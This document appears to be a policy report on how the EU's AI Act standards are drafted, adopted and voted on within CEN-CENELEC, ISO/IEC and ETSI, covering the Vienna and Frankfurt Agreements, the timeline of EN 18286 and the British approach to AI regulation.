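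CEN can lead only if it justifies doing so and a simple majority of the ISO committee's P-members from outside CEN agree. As estimated earlier, about 25 of SC 42's 49 P-members are from outside CEN and CENELEC. If all of them voted, at least 13 would have to agree before JTC 21 could lead. When CEN leads, its experts write the draft, and non-European countries rely on observers and comments until the vote. CEN promises to respond adequately to those comments. The Frankfurt Agreement has no general option for CENELEC to lead, but the IEC and CENELEC boards can agree to put a particular European draft to a parallel vote.

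Common modifications are additions, alterations or deletions that CENELEC makes to an IEC text for all CENELEC members. Suppose IEC approves a robustness standard without the hidden-text test that country D wanted in the earlier example. CENELEC could add the test as a common modification, and every CENELEC country would have to adopt it. IEC members outside CENELEC have no vote on the change, though CENELEC offers it to IEC for the next revision.

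Such changes are hard to spot from a standard's published number. KAN's *European amendments to IEC standards* explains that an identical text appears as "EN IEC" followed by a number, while a modified one has the same number without the letters "IEC". If CENELEC decides on a modification after publication, it issues a separate amendment, so a company also has to check for those.

CENELEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Frankfurt Agreement* (2017) describes an annex that replaces references to other IEC standards with references to their European counterparts, including counterparts with common modifications. A laboratory that follows the references in the European edition may therefore use a different test method from the IEC one, even though the main text is identical.

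### When one vote passes and the other fails

According to CENELEC (2023), all 34 of its members also belong to IEC, so each can vote twice on the same draft. A member may have good reason to vote yes in one body and no in the other, because no member has to adopt an IEC standard, whereas a European standard replaces conflicting national ones. For example, a national committee could support a robustness test as one international method among several but oppose making it the only national standard.

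The two ballots can also produce different results when each country votes the same way in both, because the bodies count votes differently. Suppose Germany, France and the Netherlands oppose a robustness standard for the AI Act, and every other country supports it. If all 49 P-members of SC 42 vote, the draft passes with 94 per cent support. In CEN, as shown earlier, opposition from the same three countries leaves it pending. If instead 17 non-European P-members oppose the draft and all the European countries support it, it fails in SC 42 and passes unanimously in CEN.

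| International vote | European vote | Vienna Agreement | Frankfurt Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | ISO and CEN publish the same text | IEC and CENELEC publish the same text |
| Passes | Fails | The two committees discuss what to do; ISO can publish alone | IEC publishes; CENELEC either goes without a European edition or develops common modifications |
| Fails | Passes | The two committees discuss what to do; CEN can proceed alone | CENELEC drops the text or adopts it as a homegrown standard |
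| Fails | Fails | Neither publishes; the committees can revise the draft | Neither publishes; CENELEC can start its own work or make IEC a new proposal |

Under both agreements, each body can approve a text even if the other rejects it. This protects ISO and IEC from a European veto, but a text defeated internationally can still become a European standard, and the countries that defeated it may have had no vote on the European edition.

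### Why a parallel text needs more than two positive votes

ISO and IEC write standards for countries with different laws, and their texts do not have to support European legislation. An SC 42 standard could give a good method for measuring the accuracy of a recruitment tool without indicating which requirements of the AI Act a company meets by using it. Annex Z, which CENELEC calls Annex ZZ, gives this information.

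The European committee is responsible for the annex even when ISO leads the project. In a parallel project under the Vienna Agreement, the annex accompanies the draft through both the ISO and CEN ballots. ISO then removes it from the international edition, while CEN keeps it in the European one. A company that buys the ISO edition gets the same technical text without the guide to its legal effect.

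For most EU laws, consultants check the text against the annex at the committee stage, at enquiry and before the final vote. A negative assessment at enquiry does not affect the ballot, but the committees may skip the final vote only if the assessment is positive.

A negative assessment before the final vote has a larger effect. It suspends the ballots in both ISO and CEN for up to 12 weeks, and the leaders of the two committees have seven weeks to agree on a remedy. CEN and ISO recommend revising the draft and having it reassessed before the vote. The committees can also have it reassessed during or after the vote or, in exceptional cases, proceed without a new assessment. Failing that, they can remove the links to EU law, abandon the project, or end the joint procedure and continue separately. Without the links, the text could still become a standard, but it would not provide a presumption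 of conformity.

For AI, the Commission's own staff assess the standards. Hallensleben lists this direct check as a response to disagreements over how to read the AI Act and what a standard needs in order to be harmonised. Citation adds a further delay. CEN-CENELEC report that in 2024 harmonised standards were cited an average of 1.2 years after publication, and that the Commission accounted for 0.9 years of this. By 2026 the Commission had reduced its part to 0.7 years.

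### Two AI texts

SC 42 developed ISO/IEC 22989, which defines concepts and terms for AI. ISO and IEC published it in 2022, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in 2023 as EN ISO/IEC 22989. JTC 21 was only about a year old when the international standard came out, so it was probably formed too late to join the drafting. But European countries had been able to comment and vote on the text in SC 42.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged, which gave their members the same vocabulary as the rest of SC 42. But because the AI Act follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, a European company may use one definition when it applies the terminology standard and another when it decides whether the Act covers its product. Terminology is not one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request, so the standard supports the others but is not a way to prove compliance. JTC 21 has since become more involved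 in the drafting. In August 2024 it was working on an amendment in parallel with SC 42, which wanted to update the text for generative AI.

ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes techniques for reducing unwanted bias throughout the life of systems that classify things or predict numbers, such as a tool that shortlists or rejects applicants. As a technical specification, it falls outside the Frankfurt Agreement's automatic procedure, but the Vienna guidelines allow parallel votes on such documents. SC 42 led the project and voted on the text at the same time as JTC 21.

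The text went through two ballots, presumably because of technical comments on the first draft, which can lead to a second draft under the guidelines. The cover of the second draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), gives a 12-week voting period, from 19 June to 11 September 2024. The 2026 guidelines set eight weeks for a second ballot. CEN-CENELEC published the European edition on 12 November 2024, two months after voting closed. Estonia's edition took effect in December, and DIN issued a German one in March 2025.

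The parallel vote gave Europe and SC 42 the same text in the same year, but it did not create a legal route to compliance. The Estonian catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's text lists no EU directive or regulation that it supports. CEN and CENELEC members do not have to withdraw conflicting national standards when they adopt a technical specification. Meanwhile, JTC 21 was drafting its own standard on managing bias, which included requirements. A hiring-software company can use TS 12791 to choose a technique but cannot rely on it for a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

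### Do international texts reach Europe?

The argument for the agreements is that they carry international texts into a large market. China's SAC has no vote in CEN, but if it persuades SC 42 to include a clause and CEN adopts the text unchanged, national bodies in 34 countries have to publish that clause. American companies benefit in the same way from what ANSI achieves in SC 42.

The published figures support this much better for electrical standards than for the rest:

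| Standards | Identical to ISO or IEC | Based on ISO or IEC, with changes | Purely European |
|---|---|---|---|
| CENELEC, end of 2025 | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| CENELEC, published in 2025 | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| CEN, 2026 | 35% | 0.2% | 65% |

The figures come from CENELEC and from CEN and ISO. At the end of 2025, CEN-CENELEC counted 11,432 standards identical to international ones out of a combined 22,809, or about half. That average does not show the difference between the two bodies, and it is a poor guide to AI, where CEN leads at least part of the work and the automatic parallel vote does not apply.

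Frankfurt's default probably explains some of the difference. The electrical industry also had international standards long before 1991, while CEN covers subjects such as construction products, where national practice varies more. It is hard to say how many of the identical standards Europe would have adopted without any agreement, since WTO rules already push standards bodies towards international texts.

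Of the CEN standards offered to the Commission for citation in support of EU law, 28.5 per cent are identical to an ISO text or based on one, compared with about 35 per cent of all CEN standards. The lower figure is more relevant to AI safety because the AI Act needs standards that have legal effect in the EU. The gap is modest and may reflect the subjects the standards cover.

The agreements do not seem to save much drafting time either. For standards without a link to EU law, CEN-CENELEC report an average of 2.6 years for texts they develop themselves and 2.7 years for those based on ISO or IEC standards. The agreements may save experts' time, because fewer people have to write the same standard twice.

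### The American criticism

American standards bodies and trade officials have complained since the 1990s that the agreements give Europeans a privileged channel into ISO and IEC. The European members can agree on a text among themselves, submit it to an international vote, and then vote for it in large numbers. Other regions have no comparable arrangement. According to *FAQs on the Vienna Agreement*, ISO's agreements with the Arab and Pan-American regional bodies generally cover only the exchange of information. ANSI belongs to the Pan-American body but cannot use it to put a joint American draft to a parallel vote.

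The rule on European leadership partly addresses this complaint, since CEN cannot take the lead against the wishes of most of the non-European P-members. In return, ISO members outside Europe may also comment on CEN drafts, even without a joint project, and the CEN committee's secretary must report back on what happened to the comments. ANSI and SAC could use this to criticise a draft from JTC 21, though they could not vote on it. SESEC's *Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements*, written by a European project that promotes European standards in China, accordingly describes the influence as mutual.

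Organisations other than the European standards bodies can also bring a finished text to an international vote. ISO can adopt documents from IEEE, for example, and Microsoft's Office format reached JTC 1 through Ecma International, an industry association.

ISO's publication figures do not suggest that it mostly approves European work. Of the 1,497 documents it published in 2025, 1,113 had no connection with CEN, 375 were joint projects and only nine were adoptions of finished CEN texts. From 2021 to 2025, 32 of its more than 7,500 publications were adopted CEN texts. However, the figures do not separate the joint projects that CEN led from those that ISO led, so European influence on that quarter of ISO's 2025 output could still be large.

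In AI, ISO led all seven parallel projects on JTC 21's list in 2024, and ANSI, as SC 42's secretariat, administered the international side, so the agreements had not given Europe control of those drafts. Europe's remaining advantage is the legal assessment, because a negative result can suspend a vote in which most of the world takes part. One of the seven projects was a standard on system logging, a subject on which the Commission had requested standards for the AI Act. If the Commission's staff found that draft inadequate just before the final vote, the US and China would also have to wait.

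## Which AI standards Europe adopted and which it wrote itself

The logging standard is one of 37 entries for the AI Act in JTC 21's project list of August 2024. The committee planned to adopt some of the others from ISO and IEC, develop some jointly with SC 42, and write the rest itself as homegrown standards. Most of the projects with a settled origin were based on international texts. But on almost every subject in the Commission's request, the text meant to have legal effect is homegrown.

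### The work programme

JTC 21 does not usually publish this list. It did so in September 2024, in a newsletter from ETUC, because of intense interest from industry, society and policymakers. For 26 of the 37 entries, the committee had settled on a route:

| Subject | Adopted from ISO/IEC | Developed in parallel | Homegrown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 22989 (concepts); 23053 (machine-learning systems) | Amendments to both for generative AI | |
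| Risk management | 23894 (guidance) | | AI risk management |
| Management of the organisation | 42001 (AI management system) | | Quality management |
| Data and bias | 8183 (data life cycle); 5259 (data quality) | TS 12791 (treating bias) | Datasets; managing bias; report on data governance |
| Logging and transparency | | 24970 (logging); 12792 (transparency taxonomy) | |
| Several subjects together | | | Trustworthiness framework |
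| Accuracy and robustness | 24029-1 and 24029-2 (robustness) | 23281 and 23282 (language) | Two projects on computer vision |
| Cybersecurity | | | Cybersecurity specifications |
| Conformity assessment | | | Assessment framework; competence of auditors |
| **Total** | **8** | **7** | **11** |

Some projects had a settled route but no final decision yet. National bodies were still voting on whether to start the two vision projects, and the adoptions of 42001 and 24029-2 were at a preliminary stage.

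Another seven entries had no settled route. JTC 21 was considering adopting three of them with changes: two further parts of the robustness series and ISO/IEC 42006, on bodies that certify AI management systems. The committee saw no need for a separate project for the other four. For example, it planned to cover accuracy thresholds in its trustworthiness framework, which would refer to an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, for measuring accuracy.

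Fifteen of the 26 settled projects were adopted or parallel texts. This count may overstate agreement with the rest of SC 42, because it gives a vocabulary the same weight as a risk management standard. The Joint Research Centre counted 37 activities and expected a small group of documents, mostly written in Europe, to set most of the requirements and refer to the others for detail. It noted that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894, the adopted text on risk management, therefore cannot give one.

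By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was developing 35 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The sheet names 22 of these documents as major, all of them written in Europe. It lists SC 42's documents separately, so it may leave adopted texts out of the 22 to avoid repetition. Adopted texts probably make up most of the other published documents, since JTC 21 had published at least seven of them by August 2024.

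JTC 21 has sometimes refused joint work because its own draft was too advanced. It gave this reason when SC 42 suggested developing the report on data governance in parallel, and again for developing a report on sustainable AI alone. JTC 21 also had a fairly mature draft on nudging, in which software steers people's choices, but it agreed to a joint project under SC 42's lead, with one editor from Europe and one from India. The drafters first had to remove the European references.

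### The choices of 2024

JTC 21 refused to develop the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly, which ETUC attributes to "the specificities of the European context". In the same year, the committee approved new European projects on quality management and conformity assessment.

ISO and IEC published a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should assign responsibilities and control risks for the AI it develops or uses. The national bodies in JTC 21 had approved a project to adopt it, with Belgium voting against. But in the project list, the need for adoption was still undecided, with a note that the Commission would not harmonise the standard.

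The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that it had assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective, and ruled the standard unsuitable.

JTC 21 nevertheless went ahead with adopting ISO/IEC 42001, holding an enquiry from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, while the enquiry on Europe's own standard, EN 18286, was also open. ETUC describes EN 18286 as the standard expected to fulfil all the legal requirements. Europe can therefore adopt an international text word for word, and oblige 34 national bodies to publish it, without giving companies any legal benefit under the AI Act. No vote could have changed this, because the Commission decides which standards to cite.

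### The argument for separate standards

The case for writing separate European standards rests on three premises:

1. The AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. The ISO and IEC texts address risks to an organisation's own aims.
3. A harmonised standard must cover the legal requirement it supports.

If all three are true, the Commission cannot cite the international texts as they stand.

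The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and its requirements for high-risk systems are meant to protect the people those systems affect. The Joint Research Centre adds that fundamental rights are a new subject for product standards. A standard for a power saw deals with injuries, but one for recruitment software also has to deal with discrimination. JTC 21 therefore could not simply copy Europe's existing product safety standards.

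The premise about ISO and IEC is truer of some texts than others. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO's general risk standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A recruitment-software company that followed it could rate the unfair rejection of older applicants as a serious or minor risk depending on whether it feared lawsuits. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not the company fears lawsuits.

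ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and societies, but lets the organisation decide how much weight to give them. The Joint Research Centre writes only that international work "tends" to protect organisations' objectives, and it finds some relevant clauses in ISO/IEC 42001. It also considered the international transparency taxonomy a possible "solid foundation" for a European standard.

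The premise is even weaker for methods of measurement. A laboratory uses the same method to count how often a tool misjudges applicants, whether the results are used to protect the applicants or the company.

The Joint Research Centre also complained in 2024 that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, such as generative AI. That complaint is weaker now that SC 42 has approved amendments on generative AI to its two main terminology standards and is writing guidance on the risks.

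A harmonised standard does not have to cover every legal requirement. In its request M/613, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as applying to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". The Commission could in principle have cited selected clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 and asked JTC 21 to fill the gaps, provided those clauses were adequate for what they covered.

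The European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman includes a stricter criterion for reviewing standards, which is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. This criterion counts against ISO/IEC 42001, but read literally it would also exclude EN 18286, since quality management is mostly about the company. Article 17 itself puts its duties on the provider, so the criterion can hardly be decisive here.

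The argument shows that JTC 21 could not adopt the international texts unchanged and rely on them alone, but it does not show that JTC 21 had to write new ones. The Joint Research Centre is also not a neutral judge, because it is part of the European Commission, which requested the standards and decides whether to cite them. Still, its main point about the meaning of risk is easy to confirm from the definitions.

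### Would modifying the international text have been quicker?

Companies that had already invested in ISO/IEC 42001 had reason to prefer a modified version of it. The drafters would have started from a finished document, and the ISO and IEC guide on adoption would have required them to identify and explain every technical change. A company that followed the original could then have seen exactly what to add.

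In the project list, JTC 21 says it uses international work wherever possible "to minimize divergence and speed up delivery". It writes its own standards where this is necessary or more efficient.

The record since 2024 only weakly supports the claim about speed. EN 18286 took about two years from project approval to publication, somewhat less than the average of 2.6 years that CEN and CENELEC report for homegrown standards with no link to EU law. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 required no drafting, yet more than a year passed between project approval and the enquiry. JTC 21 probably gave it low priority because it would have no legal effect. The joint logging standard, which ISO leads, was still unfinished in July 2026.

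Modifying the standard would also have been awkward here. Changing the meaning of "risk" would have changed every clause that tells a company to assess or treat risks, even where the wording stayed the same, so companies might have underestimated the difference between the two versions.

The claim that modifying existing standards would have been less divisive is more convincing. The Joint Research Centre reports that disputes over which new projects to start, and what each should cover, tested "the limits of decision-making processes" and caused delays. An existing text would have settled some of those questions in advance, but the same experts might have spent the time arguing over how to modify it.

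### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 compared

Anyone can read the scopes of the two standards, the structure of ISO/IEC 42001, and the text of Article 17, which EN 18286 has to cover. The standards bodies sell the full text of both standards. Now that the Official Journal cites EN 18286, people should also be able to request it from the Commission under the Court's 2024 ruling.

CEN wrote EN 18286 mainly for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. A bank that licenses a recruitment tool would therefore have little use for EN 18286, but it could apply ISO/IEC 42001 to how it uses the tool.

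| ISO/IEC 42001 | Counterpart in Article 17 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 4: the organisation decides what its management system covers | Applies to the provider's high-risk systems | The provider cannot leave a high-risk system out |
| Clause 5: policy, leadership and responsibilities | Accountability of management and staff | Small |
| Clauses 6 and 8: assess and treat risks, and assess effects on people | Risk management under Article 9 | The organisation sets its own risk criteria; the Act specifies the harms to prevent |
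| Clause 7: resources, competence and documents | Resources and record-keeping | Small |
| Annex A: controls for data, design and testing | Procedures for data, design and testing | The organisation can omit a control if it justifies this; the Act's list is mandatory |
| Clause 9: check how well the management system works | Monitor the product after sale | One mainly concerns the organisation, the other the product |
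| Clause 10: correct failures | Report serious incidents | The Act requires the provider to inform the authorities |
| No specific clause | Strategy for complying with the Act; communication with authorities | Specific to regulation |

The European and international work overlaps considerably in leadership, resources and documentation. JTC 21 said its quality management project "complements, and builds on" several ISO/IEC standards, including 42001, so a company that follows 42001 does not have to start again.

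The differences matter most after the recruitment tool is sold. If an update makes it reject many more women, under ISO/IEC 42001 the company should detect the problem through its own monitoring, correct it and follow its plan for informing users. Article 17 also requires a system for collecting data from products in use and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

### Testing accuracy and robustness

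SC 42 is writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series of documents on testing AI. In November 2025 ETUC listed four parts as technical specifications. Two of them, an overview of testing and a part on verification and validation, were close to publication. The other two were on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and on the quality of systems that generate text from prompts. These are directly relevant to large language models, which the Commission's request does not cover unless a company builds one into a high-risk system.

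In 2024 JTC 21 was considering adopting another international document on testing AI, ISO/IEC 29119-11, and expected that it would need changes for Europe. Portail Qualité lists no general European testing standard among the committee's major projects in July 2026. JTC 21 could still adopt the 42119 series or refer to it, so Europe and the other members of SC 42 may still end up sharing a testing method.

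Most of the methods for assessing robustness come from international work. The ISO/IEC 24029 series includes an overview, a part on formal methods and one on statistical methods. With a formal method, a laboratory tries to prove mathematically that no change to the input within a defined range will alter the system's output. Such a proof gives a strong guarantee, but only within that range, and is hard to produce for a large model. With a statistical method, the laboratory tests a sample and estimates how often the output changes, as in the earlier example of 200 job applications with spelling mistakes. JTC 21 had adopted the overview by August 2024. The part on statistical methods was out for an international vote in December 2025.

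JTC 21 and SC 42 are jointly writing ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating systems that process language, while JTC 21 is writing EN 18281, on computer vision, alone. ETUC summarises the two scopes in almost the same words, saying that both standards specify how to measure the quality of a system's results and how to select, apply and interpret evaluation methods. Fundamental rights are therefore unlikely to explain why JTC 21 is writing the vision standard alone. It may simply have found this more efficient.

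It does not seem to have gained much time by doing so. In December 2025 the language standard was at the committee stage and the vision standard was still a working draft. But the language project had started earlier, so the difference may have little to do with the route. Neither was finished as of July 2026.

These documents describe how to measure performance, while the European texts are supposed to govern what a company does with the measurements. The Joint Research Centre wants requirements that make a provider show that its choices suit the system's purpose and risks. Like Bisconti and Galisai, it does not expect a general standard to set thresholds for every system. The maker of the recruitment tool could use an international method to count errors, but would then have to show a European assessor that its error rate is acceptable for applicants.

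It is less clear which European document will contain these requirements. In 2024 they belonged to a single trustworthiness framework. By November 2025 JTC 21 had split it in two, with accuracy and robustness in the second part, and expected to send that part to enquiry in February 2026. In July 2026 Portail Qualité listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, but no separate project for accuracy and robustness. The committee may have moved the work elsewhere, since the list covers only major standards and the Commission's request still includes both subjects.

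### The delays and the measures of October 2025

When the European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Later that year it sent comments on the cybersecurity draft, which the drafting team had to rewrite extensively. The risk management group had more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and the datasets group was short of contributions.

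ETUC reports that Commission officials told JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, so there was evidently no general shortage of participants. Many of the same specialists are also in demand at SC 42, and writing separate European standards adds to their work.

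CEN and CENELEC's technical boards intervened twice. On 30 September 2025 they stopped registering new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the responsible working group had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. In mid-October they adopted the exceptional measures mentioned earlier. As CEN-CENELEC describe them, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. If an enquiry vote was positive, CEN could publish the draft without a formal vote.

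Normally the committee can skip the formal vote only if no comment leads to a technical change. Under the exceptional measures, JTC 21 would publish first and deal with the comments in the next edition, which it would begin preparing immediately.

Some experts in the working groups expressed concerns, according to ETUC, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan in response. The newsletter does not give the details, but relying on a small group of already active experts favours countries and organisations that can afford to send someone to every meeting. Postponing comments also makes it harder for a national body to support a draft while asking for improvements, so it may have to vote no if it wants a change in the first edition. This is a bigger problem for BSI than for most national bodies, because it cannot block mandated work and depends on persuading the others.

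CEN and CENELEC defend the package as temporary and point out that the working groups still see the drafts and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. This is a reasonable defence on access, but a body whose comment arrives too late still cannot affect the text that companies will first use. If the Commission requested the standard, its review before citation offers some protection against serious defects.

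The Commission also told JTC 21 that it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry, which should reduce the risk of a late rejection. Commission officials have no vote, but this lets them ask for changes before the national bodies vote.

### What is finished and what is not

EN 18286 had an easier path than the other drafts. The working group agreed on its text unanimously on 14 October 2025. CEN then held a formal vote, which closed in June 2026, rather than using the new shortcut. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and identifies the official notice as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which led to its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

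The citation took three months from adoption, well under the 2024 average of 1.2 years from publication. The Commission's early involvement probably helped. The decision also bears on the uncertainty over whether the presumption of conformity extends to Article 17. The Commission described the presumption in M/613 as covering Articles 9 to 15, but by citing a quality management standard it has in practice accepted a wider reading.

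CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect in claiming that it "changes everything". The standard gives the maker of a recruitment tool a recognised way to organise its quality management, but the company still has no cited standard for showing that the tool is accurate or its training data suitable.

| Requested subject | European text | Latest stage | Related ISO/IEC text |
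|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited October 2026 | 42001 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from May 2026 | 23894 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft dated July 2026 | 24970 |
| Information for users | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 | 12792 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 | 42105 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias | In development, July 2026 | 5259; TS 12791 |
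| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft dated July 2026 | 27090 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 | 42007 |
| Accuracy | No separate project named in July 2026 | Unclear | 4213; 23282 |
| Robustness | No separate project named in July 2026 | Unclear | 24029 |

"prEN" marks a draft. The dates for logging and cybersecurity come from Slovenian editions in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). These editions suggest that both drafts had reached enquiry by then. Logging now has two texts, an international one that JTC 21 helped to develop and a European one written for the AI Act.

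In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems should apply only once standards and other support were available. Parliament and Council set fixed dates instead. If no standard on accuracy has been cited by 2 December 2027, the recruitment-software company will still have to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Unless the Commission adopts common specifications, the company will have to justify for itself what level is appropriate.

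## The United Kingdom and the United States

The AI Act and its December 2027 deadline do not apply to a recruitment-software company that serves only British employers. Britain's national standards body, BSI, still votes on the standards for the Act and publishes the ones it is bound to adopt. American developers supply much of the AI that Europeans use and must follow the Act when they sell in the EU, but their national body, ANSI, has no vote in CEN or CENELEC.

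### What BSI does with a European standard

Brexit changed BSI's status in Europe more than its daily work. CEN-CENELEC (2021) announced a new membership category for BSI that kept its duty to adopt European standards. That December, BSI assured British companies in *Stability for trade and standards making* that it kept all its rights to run committees, take part in the work and adopt the results. According to BMTA's *BSI continues membership of CEN and CENELEC* (2022), BSI also kept its seats on the technical boards, although its representation in the governing bodies changed.

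A vote on a European standard usually binds BSI. When it does, the British edition can differ from the European text only in its cover, a national foreword and national annexes. The 2026 CEN-CENELEC rules also require BSI to report twice a year on its adoption of European standards that support British legislation.

The British edition of an AI Act standard therefore includes the annex that links its clauses to the Act, although the Act does not apply in Great Britain and British law gives the annex no effect. Great Britain's counterpart to citation in the Official Journal is designation, in which ministers publish a reference to a standard on the government's website. Authorities then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the corresponding British requirements. For products such as toys and machinery, one European text can create a presumption of conformity in both the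 EU and Great Britain. Ministers cannot create that presumption for EN 18286, the quality management standard, because British law has no matching requirements for high-risk AI.

Suppose the recruitment-software company follows BS EN 18286 and sells its tool to employers in Dublin and Leeds. In Ireland, once the high-risk rules apply, the company can rely on a presumption of conformity for its quality management, because the British and European texts are identical. The UK offers no such presumption, though the company can still show the Leeds customer a certificate or use the standard in court as evidence of care.

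Parliament has made this gap easier to close for physical products. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make rules that treat a product as meeting a British requirement if it meets a specified EU one. They might use that power for machinery that contains AI, but the power would probably do little for software sold over the internet.

### British AI law and the AI Security Institute

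The UK regulates AI through general laws on subjects such as data protection, product safety and employment, which existing regulators enforce. In September 2026 a government spokesperson conceded that ministers should not assume this approach would always be enough, as reported in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's human rights committee called for comprehensive AI legislation the same month. The government replied on 20 November, again emphasising the existing regulators.

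Two days earlier, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten things the UK lacks, including mandatory incident reporting and any power to halt a model's deployment. The report also finds that the UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee wants the government to make those decisions and answer to Parliament for them. In the terms used earlier, politicians would set the pass mark, and a standards body could then help to measure performance against it.

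The government's main source of expertise is the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, which tests advanced models and researches their risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises its work but notes that it is not a regulator. Developers cooperate voluntarily, so the institute has no guaranteed access to a model before release, though it does get access in practice. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported in October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

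Meanwhile, on 19 October, ministers tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding AI-related cyber incidents and preventing repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The two accounts may differ because so much depends on the secondary legislation. Ministers could use that legislation to refer to a British AI security standard, which would give the standard the legal force it now lacks.

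A dedicated AI law seems further off. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit, covering human oversight, transparency and incident reporting, independent evaluation, and beneficial uses of AI. He gave no timetable for a British bill. In a letter partly included in the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the AI Security Institute warned that companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development".

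A week later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law that would require independent testing of advanced models. He argued that most of the developers are in the US and China and might keep their technology out of a country that regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that such a law is "not something any one country could pass".

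The EU has passed an AI law and the UK has not. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, compared with the US. The difference is consistent with Reynolds's fear, but it is small, and the AI Act is only one of several possible causes. The UK figure also shows that a country without an AI law can face delays. If Smith is right about the cyber bill, ministers have in any case sought a power to impose some of the testing that Reynolds rejects.

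British policy thus depends on agreement among governments. The AI Security Institute is to supply technical proposals before the next G20 meeting in Miami, but BSI has no obvious role at this stage. If the G20 agreed on independent evaluation, somebody would still have to specify the tests, and the UK has recent experience of turning its own text into a standard.

### A British code becomes a European standard

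In January 2025 the UK government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code on protecting AI systems from attack. It built on guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had written with its American counterpart, CISA. The code states that it was meant to help create a global standard in ETSI.

| Date | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | Voluntary code, after consultation in 2024 | UK government |
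| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223, a technical specification | ETSI members |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | Public comment and vote on the European version | National standards bodies |
| 8 December 2025 | Adoption of EN 304 223 | ETSI, after the vote |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national editions and for withdrawing conflicting standards | National standards bodies |

The dates from April 2025 onwards come from ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The code became a European standard in just over ten months, while EN 18286 took about two years. ETSI received a finished text with an implementation guide, and the government had already consulted on it abroad. The Commission had not requested the standard, so the drafters did not have to satisfy the AI Act.

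Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes the last stage from the perspective of the department that wrote the code. National bodies such as BSI ran the ballot, while the department, BSI and the AI Standards Hub, a British research partnership, gathered comments in the UK. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that national bodies from more than 30 European countries took part. A text written by the British government and refined by ETSI's members thus became a national standard across Europe, without the UK having any special voting rights.

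The ETSI standard sets out 13 principles for developers and for organisations that run AI systems, from design to disposal. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks. In this attack, someone places instructions in material that the system will read, as when a job applicant hides text in a CV to fool a recruitment tool. Country D in the earlier example added a test for this. The ETSI standard is more general and does not limit how often an attack may succeed, so a regulator would still have to set a limit.

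Some of its provisions are also only recommendations. Organisations that run AI systems "shall" log what the system and its users do. An update can invalidate the result of an earlier security test, but the provision that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again is only a "should".

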